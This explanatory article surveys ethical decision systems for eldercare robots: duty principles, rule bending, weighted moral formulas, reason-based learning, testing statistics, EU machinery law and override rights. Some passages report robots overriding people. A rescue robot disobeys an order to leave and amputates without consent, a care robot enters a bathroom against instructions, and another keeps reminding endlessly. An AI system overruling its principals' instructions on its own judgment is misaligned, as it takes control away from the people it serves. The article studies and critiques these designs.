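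Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, expect ethicists to agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. They think a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This is a sensible restriction on which tasks to give a robot, but a robot that has found a tablet the resident hasn't taken can't avoid the decision. It either tells a care worker or leaves the resident alone, so a designer has to choose a default even for cases that divide ethicists.

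The two Andersons also describe a principle as defining a transitive order, which can't contain cycles of preference, but the ten-clause principle can produce them. Suppose three actions differ only in readiness and good to the patient, with scores of (−2, +1) for A, (0, 0) for B and (+2, −1) for C. One clause allows a loss of up to three degrees of readiness for one degree of good, so A ranks above B and B above C. But choosing A over C would lose four degrees of readiness, which exceeds the limit, and a different clause ranks C above A. The robot's choice could then depend on the order in which it compares the actions. Such scores may never arise with the robot's present tasks, but a designer who adds tasks should check for cycles.

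In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running the approach in both a simulated and a real robot.

### When a robot may bend a rule

Ramanayake and Nallur instead use *pro-social rule bending*, a term from research on people that means deliberately breaking a rule to improve someone's welfare. For example, a nurse might let a visitor stay past visiting hours because a patient is frightened. Ramanayake and Nallur's robots start with fixed rules but may depart from one if an expert's past judgements and the robot's own settings both support it.

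Ramanayake and Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, first simulated a robot that follows a resident around her home. She tells it not to follow her into the bathroom, where she normally spends about ten minutes. In one test she never comes out. A robot that only obeys rules waits outside indefinitely, one that adds up autonomy, wellbeing and its own availability goes in after about 135 simulated minutes, and the rule-bending robot goes in after about 21.

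The rule-bending robot's caution can also make it intrude needlessly. In another test the resident is simply taking a 20-minute bath, and the robot goes in at the same moment as before. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that the method is not infallible. The robot can't distinguish a long bath from a collapse, and they had set it to put wellbeing well ahead of autonomy. A robot that called through the door first would often avoid the problem, but they gave this one only three options: stay out, go in or go to charge.

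### The medication-reminding robot

The governor in Ramanayake and Nallur's medication robot has two rules. The robot must not disobey the resident's instructions, and it must report to the care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine. Recording such a missed dose without reporting it therefore breaks the second rule, even if the medicine is trivial.

The governor also scores each option for autonomy and wellbeing. Besides the autonomy scores of +0.5 for recording and −0.7 for reporting, it gives +1 for obeying an instruction, such as a request to snooze, and 0 if the resident has given no instruction. For wellbeing, the governor uses a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve, over the possible effects of a missed dose. The curve moves towards −1, the worst value, as the medicine becomes more important or the resident misses more doses. The governor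 takes the most probable value as its score. Follow-ups count as fractions of a missed dose. Without them, Ramanayake and Nallur's formula gives the following approximate wellbeing scores for recording:

| Medicine | No earlier missed doses | Two earlier missed doses |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| Blood pressure medication | −0.82 | −0.91 |
| Insulin | −0.97 | −0.98 |

A first missed dose of insulin can be fatal, but on this scale it is only 0.15 worse than a missed blood pressure tablet. The gap between the tablet and the painkiller is twice as large. A governor that relied on these scores alone could easily underestimate the danger of missing insulin.

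The robot also has a library of judged cases. A practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care judged whether each action was acceptable and named the value that judgment was meant to serve. In a new situation, the governor finds the three most similar cases and gives the closer ones more weight.

Finally, whoever sets up the robot chooses its *character*, which consists of settings for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks. These settings matter most when the practitioner would approve of breaking a rule. If C is the setting for a value, an action must score at least (10 − C)/10 on the value the practitioner wanted to serve, and at least −(10 − C)/10 on the other value. Its risk must also stay below a limit that rises steeply with the risk setting.

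Suppose a home sets autonomy to 8 and wellbeing to 3, and the practitioner would record a missed painkiller out of respect for autonomy. Recording must score at least 0.2 for autonomy and −0.7 for wellbeing. For a first missed dose, it scores 0.5 for autonomy and −0.52 for wellbeing, so the governor permits it if the risk is low enough. After two earlier missed doses, the wellbeing score falls to −0.77, which is below the minimum, so the governor blocks it.

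If the practitioner disapproves of breaking the rule, no character setting can permit it. Even a home that sets autonomy to the maximum therefore can't make the robot stay silent about insulin, as long as the nearest cases are right.

### Four characters in six cases

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters. Two put autonomy first, but one was very cautious about risk and the other was bold. The third had moderate settings for autonomy, wellbeing and risk, and the fourth was bold and put wellbeing first. The tests covered three medicines, each with either no earlier missed doses or two. The simulated resident kept snoozing and acknowledging reminders without taking the medicine.

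Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The table shows their ratings in brackets. "At once" means after the first broken acknowledgement, and "later" means after at least one follow-up.

| Medicine and earlier missed doses | Practitioner's opinion | Autonomy, cautious | Autonomy, bold | Mixed | Wellbeing, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | Record later | Keeps reminding (3, 3) | Records later (4, 5) | Records later (4, 4) | Reports later (4, 3) |
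| Blood pressure, none | Report later | Reports later (4, 5) | Reports later (4, 5) | Reports later (4, 4) | Reports at once (4, 3) |
| Insulin, none | Report at once | Reports at once (4, 4) | Reports at once (5, 4) | Reports at once (5, 5) | Reports at once (5, 5) |
| Painkiller, two | Record later | Keeps reminding (3, 3) | Records later (4, 4) | Keeps reminding (3, 2) | Reports at once (3, 4) |
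| Blood pressure, two | Report at once | Reports at once (5, 3) | Reports at once (5, 3) | Reports at once (4, 4) | Reports at once (5, 5) |
| Insulin, two | Report at once | Reports at once (5, 5) | Reports at once (5, 4) | Reports at once (5, 4) | Reports at once (5, 5) |

The characters differ most over painkillers. The cautious autonomy robot won't record the missed dose, because that carries more risk than its settings allow, so it keeps giving reminders. The mixed robot records a first missed dose but not a third, because by then recording lowers wellbeing too much. It won't report the third missed dose either, because that would reduce autonomy too much, so it gives reminders endlessly. This behaviour received the only rating of 2.

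The ethicists disliked endless reminding more than rule bending. They gave recording, which breaks the reporting rule, an average of 4.2 and endless reminding 2.8. A designer could fix the problem by limiting the number of reminders and choosing in advance what the robot does when it reaches the limit.

The ratings are hard to interpret as judgements of what is best for the resident, because Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to consider the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. All four robots report immediately after two missed blood pressure tablets, yet one ethicist rated the autonomy robots 3 and the wellbeing robot 5, because they expected a robot with such a strong preference for autonomy to overrule the practitioner. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acts according to its character. Two raters are also too few to show how much ethicists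 in general would agree.

A home can tune the robot by changing its character or editing the cases. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that no character setting can meet some combinations of demands. In their example, a home wants the robot to report a missed painkiller at once but to record a missed blood pressure tablet after follow-ups. This could be reasonable if, for instance, the painkiller controls severe pain after an operation and the resident's blood pressure is only slightly high. But a wellbeing setting high enough to make the robot report the missed painkiller would also make it report the missed tablet, since the model assigns more harm to missing the tablet. They think a different way of representing character could solve this, and say the present version is not meant for real use.

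### Agent, deed and consequence

The neuroethicist Veljko Dubljević and colleagues start from how people make moral judgements. Their *Agent-Deed-Consequence* model has three parts: the character or intention of the person acting, the act itself, and its results. In an example from North Carolina State University, where Dubljević works, a nurse has to treat someone in more urgent need, so she lies to a patient who is making obnoxious demands. Most people think lying is bad but would accept it here.

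*Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* turns the model into a formula for machines:

M = A × W_A + D × W_D + C × W_C.

A, D and C are ratings from 1 to 5 for agent, deed and consequence. A programmer or user sets the weights, which add up to 1. The paper applies the formula to an invented building collapse in which a robot finds two survivors, one with a trapped leg, while two more people lie deeper in the rubble.

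| What the robot does | Ratings (A, D, C) | Score with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amputates without consent and leaves with two survivors | 4, 4, 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Amputates with consent and leaves when told to | 5, 4, 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Amputates with consent, disobeys an order to leave and saves all four | 4, 4, 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

The robot would disobey and keep searching. But the top rating for consequences assumes that the search succeeds. If the building collapsed and everyone died, a rating of 1 would lower the score to 2.8 with the first set of weights. Searching would then beat leaving only if its chance of success was above about 69%. The paper acknowledges that a robot would have to predict consequences in advance.

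The deed ratings are odder, because amputating someone's leg without consent gets a 4, the same as amputating with consent. Only the agent's rating distinguishes the two. A weighted sum also allows a high consequence rating to make up for low ratings on agent and deed. With the second set of weights, an action rated 1 for agent, 1 for deed and 5 for consequence scores 3.4, the same as the first option in the table. This fits poorly with the original model, which predicts a negative judgement when any component is negative.

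ZME Science's *How should a computer go about telling right from wrong?* reports that Dubljević's team found strong experimental evidence for the model in people's snap judgements about mundane and dramatic situations. This suggests which considerations people use, but it does not show that a robot following the formula would treat a resident well. NC State (2025) describes further work in which researchers express the model in *deontic logic*, which represents what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They name healthcare robots as one possible use, but their worked examples concern public safety and waste management. Bioethics Today also suggests the model for carebots. None of these accounts reports a test with an assistive robot.

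### Building reasons into reinforcement learning

Explicit reasoning can also direct a robot that learns its tasks by trial and error. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes using moral reasons to build a *shield*, which removes forbidden actions from the robot's choices. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) develops the idea into a working prototype.

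Her simulated agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, where the agent could knock them into the river, and others may already be drowning. The agent reasons with moral *default rules*, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them. One rule gives it a reason to rescue anyone in the water, and another gives it a reason not to push anyone who is on the bridge. When the agent can't satisfy both, it follows an order of priority.

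The agent starts without these rules. If it ignores a drowning person, a *moral judge* tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. It learns which rules take priority from feedback on conflicts between them. One module then enforces prohibitions by blocking actions, and another uses a trained network to carry out duties that require a series of moves, such as rescue.

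A care robot might learn that untaken insulin is a reason to get help and that a resident's request for privacy is a reason not to report it. A care worker's correction could teach the robot that the need for help outweighs the request for privacy, and it would apply that priority to every resident in the same position. A resident could also read both reasons and contest them.

Dargasz's agent learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. She also compared it with a multi-objective agent trained so that ethical conduct earns the most reward, and the results were promising. But the tests used simulated bridge worlds, and the moral judge that gave the feedback was a program with fixed rules. People would give less consistent feedback, and two care workers might teach the robot opposite priorities.

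The logic also can't establish that the reasons are good. Dargasz considers an agent that prioritizes rescue and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to save another. She argues that this could count as sound moral reasoning, though many people would disagree. She also describes the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a weakness. A default rule about insulin treats a 2% chance that the resident has missed her dose the same as a 98% chance, unless a designer decides how certain the robot must be.

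### Comparison with learned trade-offs

Explicit systems usually allow better explanations. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot logs which rules an action breaks, which judged cases influenced the decision, and whether the robot's character or its risk limit determined the outcome. A care worker who disagrees can find the case and change it. A multi-objective learner can report the expected loss of autonomy for a given gain in wellbeing, but an engineer would struggle to trace those estimates to any decision a person made.

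Readable rules alone are not enough for a robot to explain its choices. Liao and colleagues note that the Andersons' existing robot could not do so because much of its knowledge was implicit in the decision tree and the clauses. They designed a system that treats each action as a claim and each clause as a possible objection to it. In the example of the refused medicine, the system chooses warning because it is the only action without an objection. The system can also detect contradictory facts, such as a battery that seems both low and full. But it takes the scores for each duty as given, so it could not explain to a resident why notifying scores worse for autonomy than warning.

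New situations cause trouble for both approaches. A fixed rule fails in situations nobody foresaw, as with the robot that waits outside the bathroom forever. The Andersons' principle can compare any two scored actions, but the scores depend on ten facts that don't include which medicine is due. A case library always returns the three nearest cases, even if none is close. A learned policy can be trained on far more simulated situations than a person could judge, but it will also produce an action in a situation unlike any of them. The distance to the nearest case at least gives the designer a simple warning signal, and a robot could ask for help when that distance is large.

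The explicit systems draw their moral knowledge from very few people. One practitioner supplied the opinions in Ramanayake and Nallur's medication robot, and the Andersons' project ethicist provided the examples behind their scores. Staff, relatives and residents often disagree about when a robot should overrule someone, so a case library written by one care professional may reflect staff priorities. Systems that learn trade-offs can have the same problem when one engineer writes the reward function, and it can be harder to see there. A case library is easier to correct because residents could judge the same cases and the care home could see where their answers differ from the practitioner's.

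Explicit rules are also generally more predictable. They give the same answer whenever the facts and scores are the same, and engineers can check a small system exhaustively. Training can provide guarantees too, but only under assumptions about the rewards and the environment. However, explicit rules can be rigid. A robot that always reports after one broken acknowledgement will do so even when the resident has gone to fetch a glass of water. Letting the robot bend rules makes it less rigid, but staff then need to know the cases and the character settings to predict what it will do. For missed insulin, a plain rule that no setting can bend is probably worth the occasional unnecessary call.

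## Testing the robot and settling who can override it

A rule that the robot must always call someone about missed insulin works only if a sensor detects the missed dose, a network carries the message and a care worker answers it. Testing shows how often all three happen. A sensible order is simulation, review by users and ethicists, a supervised trial, and monitoring in service. The last two involve real residents, so the designer should find as many faults as possible before the trial.

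### From simulation to daily use

In simulation, a robot can face ten thousand missed insulin doses without harming anyone. The designer can also create faults, such as a flat battery or a sensor that reports a dose nobody took. These runs show whether the robot keeps to its limits and rules, provided the designer looks at the worst episodes as well as the average, but they can't show whether the simulated resident resembles a real one. In Ramanayake and Nallur's tests, the simulated resident kept acknowledging reminders without taking her medicine, so the robot was never tested with someone who acknowledged a reminder and took the tablet half an hour later.

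Residents, relatives, care staff and ethicists can then watch recordings of simulated episodes and say what they find unacceptable. This catches behaviour that fits the robot's settings but people dislike, such as the endless reminding that ethicists rated lowest in the medication study. But Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* that older people and care staff often know little about robots and may not foresee their effects without seeing one in use. For example, someone who approves of three reminders in a recording may feel differently if the third comes at six in the morning in their own home.

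In a supervised trial, the robot works with real residents while a staff member stands by to stop it. At first it can record what it would have done while a care worker makes the decisions. It can then make decisions about painkillers by itself before anyone trusts it with insulin. A trial reveals misheard speech, awkward doorsteps and extra work for staff. It is much less likely to reveal rare failures, because it includes few episodes and an attentive care worker may correct a problem before anyone counts it.

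Monitoring the robot in service can detect slow changes, such as a sensor that becomes less accurate or a resident who stops keeping her own pill calendar. But monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, and only if somebody records it. The home should decide in advance what would take the robot out of service, for example a single failure to call about missed insulin. After a major software update, the designer has to repeat much of the testing, because the old results came from the previous software.

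### How much testing a rare violation needs

Suppose a robot completes 300 medication cycles without breaking a rule. If its true violation rate is p and the cycles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If the true rate were above 1%, at least 95% of such tests would have found at least one violation. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. A robot that reminds a resident three times a day goes through 1,095 cycles a year, so at a rate of 1% it would commit about 11 violations.

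| Independent episodes with no violation | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| 3,300 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The last column is for one resident. In a home with 40 residents, even 3,300 episodes without a violation would not rule out about 40 violations a year. If exactly one violation occurs during the test, the designer needs about 470 episodes in total to support a bound of 1%.

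Ordinary cycles also rarely test a rule that applies only when something goes wrong. If a resident misses one insulin dose in 50, then 300 cycles will contain about six missed doses. A robot that calls for help all six times could still have a failure rate of up to 39%, by the same formula. The designer therefore needs to test the robot on several hundred missed doses, which in practice means simulating them.

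Simulated residents who behave alike make all these figures too favourable. Suppose the 300 episodes come from ten simulated residents, with 30 episodes each. If the robot's success depends entirely on the resident, 29 of each resident's 30 episodes add no information. The designer has effectively run only ten tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. A standard approximation for grouped data gives the effective number of episodes as

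n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total, m is the number of episodes per resident and ρ is the correlation between episodes with the same resident. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 episodes count as about 77, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%.

Even this correction is valid only if the simulated residents are a fair sample of real ones. If nobody has programmed a resident who puts her tablets in her pocket, a million episodes without a failure won't show how the robot responds to one. Adding different kinds of resident is usually a better use of a designer's time than running the same ones again. Real trials have the same weakness on a smaller scale, since 300 cycles may come from three people over about a month.

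### Robots in real care homes

Yuan's group reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential aged care, published between 2006 and 2022. They judged the robots by four values from the care ethicist Joan Tronto: *attentiveness* (noticing what someone needs), *responsibility* (taking on the task of meeting that need), *competence* (doing it well), and *responsiveness* (finding out how the person received the care).

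The robots were weakest at attentiveness. In one study, a resident told a robot he was worried about whether a nurse had given him the right doses of medicine, and the robot dismissed his worry. Testing only a medication robot's reminders would miss this failure, which matters because his remark might be the first sign of a real error. In another study, residents became confused when a robot answered their questions wrongly. A caregiver noticed, answered the questions herself and switched the robot to playing music, which the residents enjoyed. This override worked because someone was in the room and knew how to use it.

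Many homes can't spare that person. The small robot Zora could not hold a conversation by itself, so caregivers had to type its words. A group activity with it took two caregivers, one to operate the robot and one to look after the residents, but care homes often had only one available. In a third study, caregivers compared their robot to another patient with dementia who needed constant attention. A trial should therefore measure how many minutes of staff time the robot takes, including supervision.

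Some robots also left caregivers less able to adapt. Staff who led walks for people with dementia normally chose the route and pace to suit the group that day, but with a robot they had to follow its programmed route and speed. When caregivers in another home designed their own games for a robot, residents liked these games better than the researchers' games, and staff used them more often. Both cases give a good practical reason to let staff change settings on site.

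Many of the robots also improved the mood of residents and staff, and one that monitored safety at night reduced caregivers' fatigue. But the robots mostly offered music, exercise, games and conversation, so these studies are weak evidence about a robot that has to weigh a resident's wishes against her health. Yuan and colleagues also excluded papers with words beginning with "medic" from their main database search, which would have removed most work on medication. Newer language models would probably handle residents' questions better than the scripted systems did.

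A more recent pilot in North Carolina, with 11 older adults and 9 family care partners, used Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot trained to offer conversation and emotional support. The researchers report in Bioethics Today that participants cared most about compatibility and the quality of the social interaction. Nearly everyone interviewed thought such a robot could help with loneliness, but many worried that it would talk down to older people. The full results are not yet published, and a study of 20 people talking to a robot cannot show how it would respond when someone refuses medicine. The researchers say future ethical guidance systems will need to address conflicting commands and when to dispense medication that a patient hasn't asked for.

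### How much control people want

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, investigated how much control people want over a household robot. They surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, 18 of them women. Participants watched a short video of a mobile robot called Stretch and read about four versions of it. For each version, they rated six statements about control, predictability, responsibility and similar matters from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings and fitted a statistical model, which predicts these scores:

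| Version of the robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user controls it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts by itself | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself on the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired professional controls it remotely | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

Involving a third party lowered the score by about two points, more than twice the effect of letting the robot act by itself. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep a sense of agency over an independent robot if they program it themselves.

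The conclusion is plausible, but 2.5 is still below the midpoint of the scale. The descriptions also differed in more than who wrote the program. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught, while the manufacturer's version might start chores without a command. The chance to take over could partly explain the taught robot's higher score.

Participants then ranked the four versions for different household tasks, six of which the researchers analysed. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two versions that act on their own. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, their top choice was most often the version they controlled. This preference was strongest for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching the user's own medication after surgery, where the manufacturer's version came last. At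 every level of risk, participants wanted to be more involved when a robot helped than when a person did.

These preferences create a problem when the robot has information its user lacks. People want the most control over health tasks, where that information could help most. For example, a resident may sincerely believe she has taken her blood pressure tablet when the robot detects it still in the box. In most cases, the robot can tell her what it has detected and leave the decision to her, because it has only that one fact and she may know others, such as that her doctor told her to skip today's dose.

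If she is too confused to respond, the robot can follow an instruction she gave in advance about her insulin. This is similar to programming the robot herself, so she might accept it more readily than a rule the manufacturer chose. The survey supports this only indirectly, because none of its scenarios involved a robot that knew something the user didn't. Its participants were also young people imagining a robot, and Yang's group wants to study people with physical disabilities next.

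### What the standards and the law require

The main international standard for these robots, ISO 13482, covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. The current text (ISO, 2014) sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and information for users. A second edition will extend the standard to service robots in homes and businesses and address physical contact between people and robots, but it will not cover medical applications. ISS, the Serbian standards body, dates the final draft of this edition to July 2025, and ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to a 2026 edition, so publication may be close or may already have happened.

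In the EU, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers most powered machines with moving parts, which would include a typical care robot. It exempts household appliances for domestic use that fall under certain other EU rules, and it isn't obvious whether a care robot in a private home counts as one. For robots that it does cover, several requirements matter here:

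- The manufacturer must assess risks in advance, including foreseeable misuse and hazards that could arise as the robot learns.
- The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct it.
- The design must prevent the robot and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation, including while the robot is learning.
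- The robot must have a stop control that takes priority over starting and, in most cases, an emergency stop.
- Where relevant, the robot must tell its operators clearly what it is going to do and why.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must also assess safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning. That could include a learned system that keeps the robot from hitting people, but probably not one that only adjusts the robot's tone of voice.

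The regulation defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health. An unwanted report about a painkiller injures nobody, so the manufacturer can comply without giving user autonomy any weight. The law also doesn't set how many reminders are too many or whether relatives may see the records. Even the duty to explain may not cover the resident, because an operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, and a person who only receives reminders may not qualify.

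The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, fills less of this gap than it once would have. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of the act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a commentary in Social Europe, objects that this leaves AI safety functions in machines without equivalent rules for two years. But the same law also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products until the same date.

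The new requirements may not cover the medication dilemma either. The European Union now defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and excludes AI meant solely for user assistance or convenience. A manufacturer could describe reminders as user assistance. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers health, which could apply to an insulin alert.

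### Who can change the robot's settings

The manufacturer and the care home have to decide for themselves who holds most override rights. The table shows one workable arrangement for the resident who has the agreement about insulin and painkillers.

| Setting | Who can change it | Check before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, distance and tone, within tested ranges | The resident, at any time | None |
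| Weights on everyday goals, such as a tidy room or a quiet one | The resident; staff can make suggestions | The robot repeats the new setting to her |
| Limits, such as the number of reminders a day | The resident and a senior care worker together | A simulation with the new limit |
| Rules about serious harm, such as reporting missed insulin | The resident and a clinician together | A simulation, and a review of who else the change affects |
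| Collision limits and safety software | The manufacturer | Every test that the change could affect |

The robot's learning component should have access only to the first two rows. Under this arrangement, relatives cannot change settings unless they legally represent the resident, so a son without that authority who wants more reports would have to persuade his mother to allow them.

Care workers also need to be able to override the robot quickly without rewriting its rules. If a worker finds it blocking a corridor, she can send it away at once, but that command should expire at the end of her shift. Otherwise, temporary commands accumulate until nobody knows how the robot is supposed to behave.

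Anyone in danger should be able to stop the robot's movement. The stop button shouldn't also cancel an insulin alert, since a resident who stops the robot's arm out of fear hasn't withdrawn from the agreement. She also needs a separate way to send the robot out of the room for privacy, preferably by voice, because she may not be able to reach a button from bed.

### Logs, refusals and appeals

For each important decision, the log should show what the robot detected, which options it considered, and which rule, limit or weight decided the outcome. It should also show who changed a setting or overrode the robot, and when. In the European Union, a robot that learns must be able to record data on safety-related decisions made by its software, which is kept for one year, and data on interventions and safety software versions, which is kept for five. These records exist only so that authorities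 can check compliance, so a resident who wants to know why the robot reported her needs a separate log that she can read or have read to her.

*Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes explainability as developers' duty to explain an AI system's general rationale, its training data and how they manage that data. It adds that patients have good reason to know which factors led to a health recommendation. A resident needs to know these factors to appeal a robot's decision, because a general account of the robot's design won't explain why it called a care worker on Tuesday.

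A detailed log is also a record of a person's private life. The resident should see her whole log, and care workers should see what they need for her care. Relatives should see only what she permits, and the manufacturer should receive fault reports without her name. Sava's team wants the robot's language model to run locally and offline, with encryption, and a home could store the log the same way.

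A resident should be able to refuse a single action, a whole function or the robot itself. If she refuses the robot, she must not lose the care it was helping to provide, because that would pressure her to accept it. If she objects to a rule she can't change alone, she should be able to tell the robot or any member of staff. Someone who didn't set the rule should then hear her appeal within a few days.

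The home also has to decide what the robot does while an appeal is pending. The robot can follow her wishes for painkillers until the decision, but for insulin it should keep reporting. The home should hear the insulin appeal sooner because she is living under a rule she has rejected.

Residents may be unhappy with the robot even if they file few appeals. In one study that Yuan and colleagues reviewed, some residents blamed themselves when a robot failed to understand them. Staff should therefore ask residents about the robot regularly instead of waiting for complaints.

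People with dementia are especially likely to go unheard. The project summary in NIH's *Fostering Ethical Adoption of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Assistive Robots* says that others often assume they can't decide and so leave them out of decisions about robots. Care partners can help interpret subtle cues, but they may also assume they know what the person wants without asking. A representative can bring an appeal for a resident who can't manage the procedure, but staff should still ask the resident herself and watch how she behaves around the robot. In another of the reviewed studies, residents showed their opposition to robot activities both verbally and nonverbally. If a resident keeps turning away when the robot approaches, staff should treat that as an objection and look into it.
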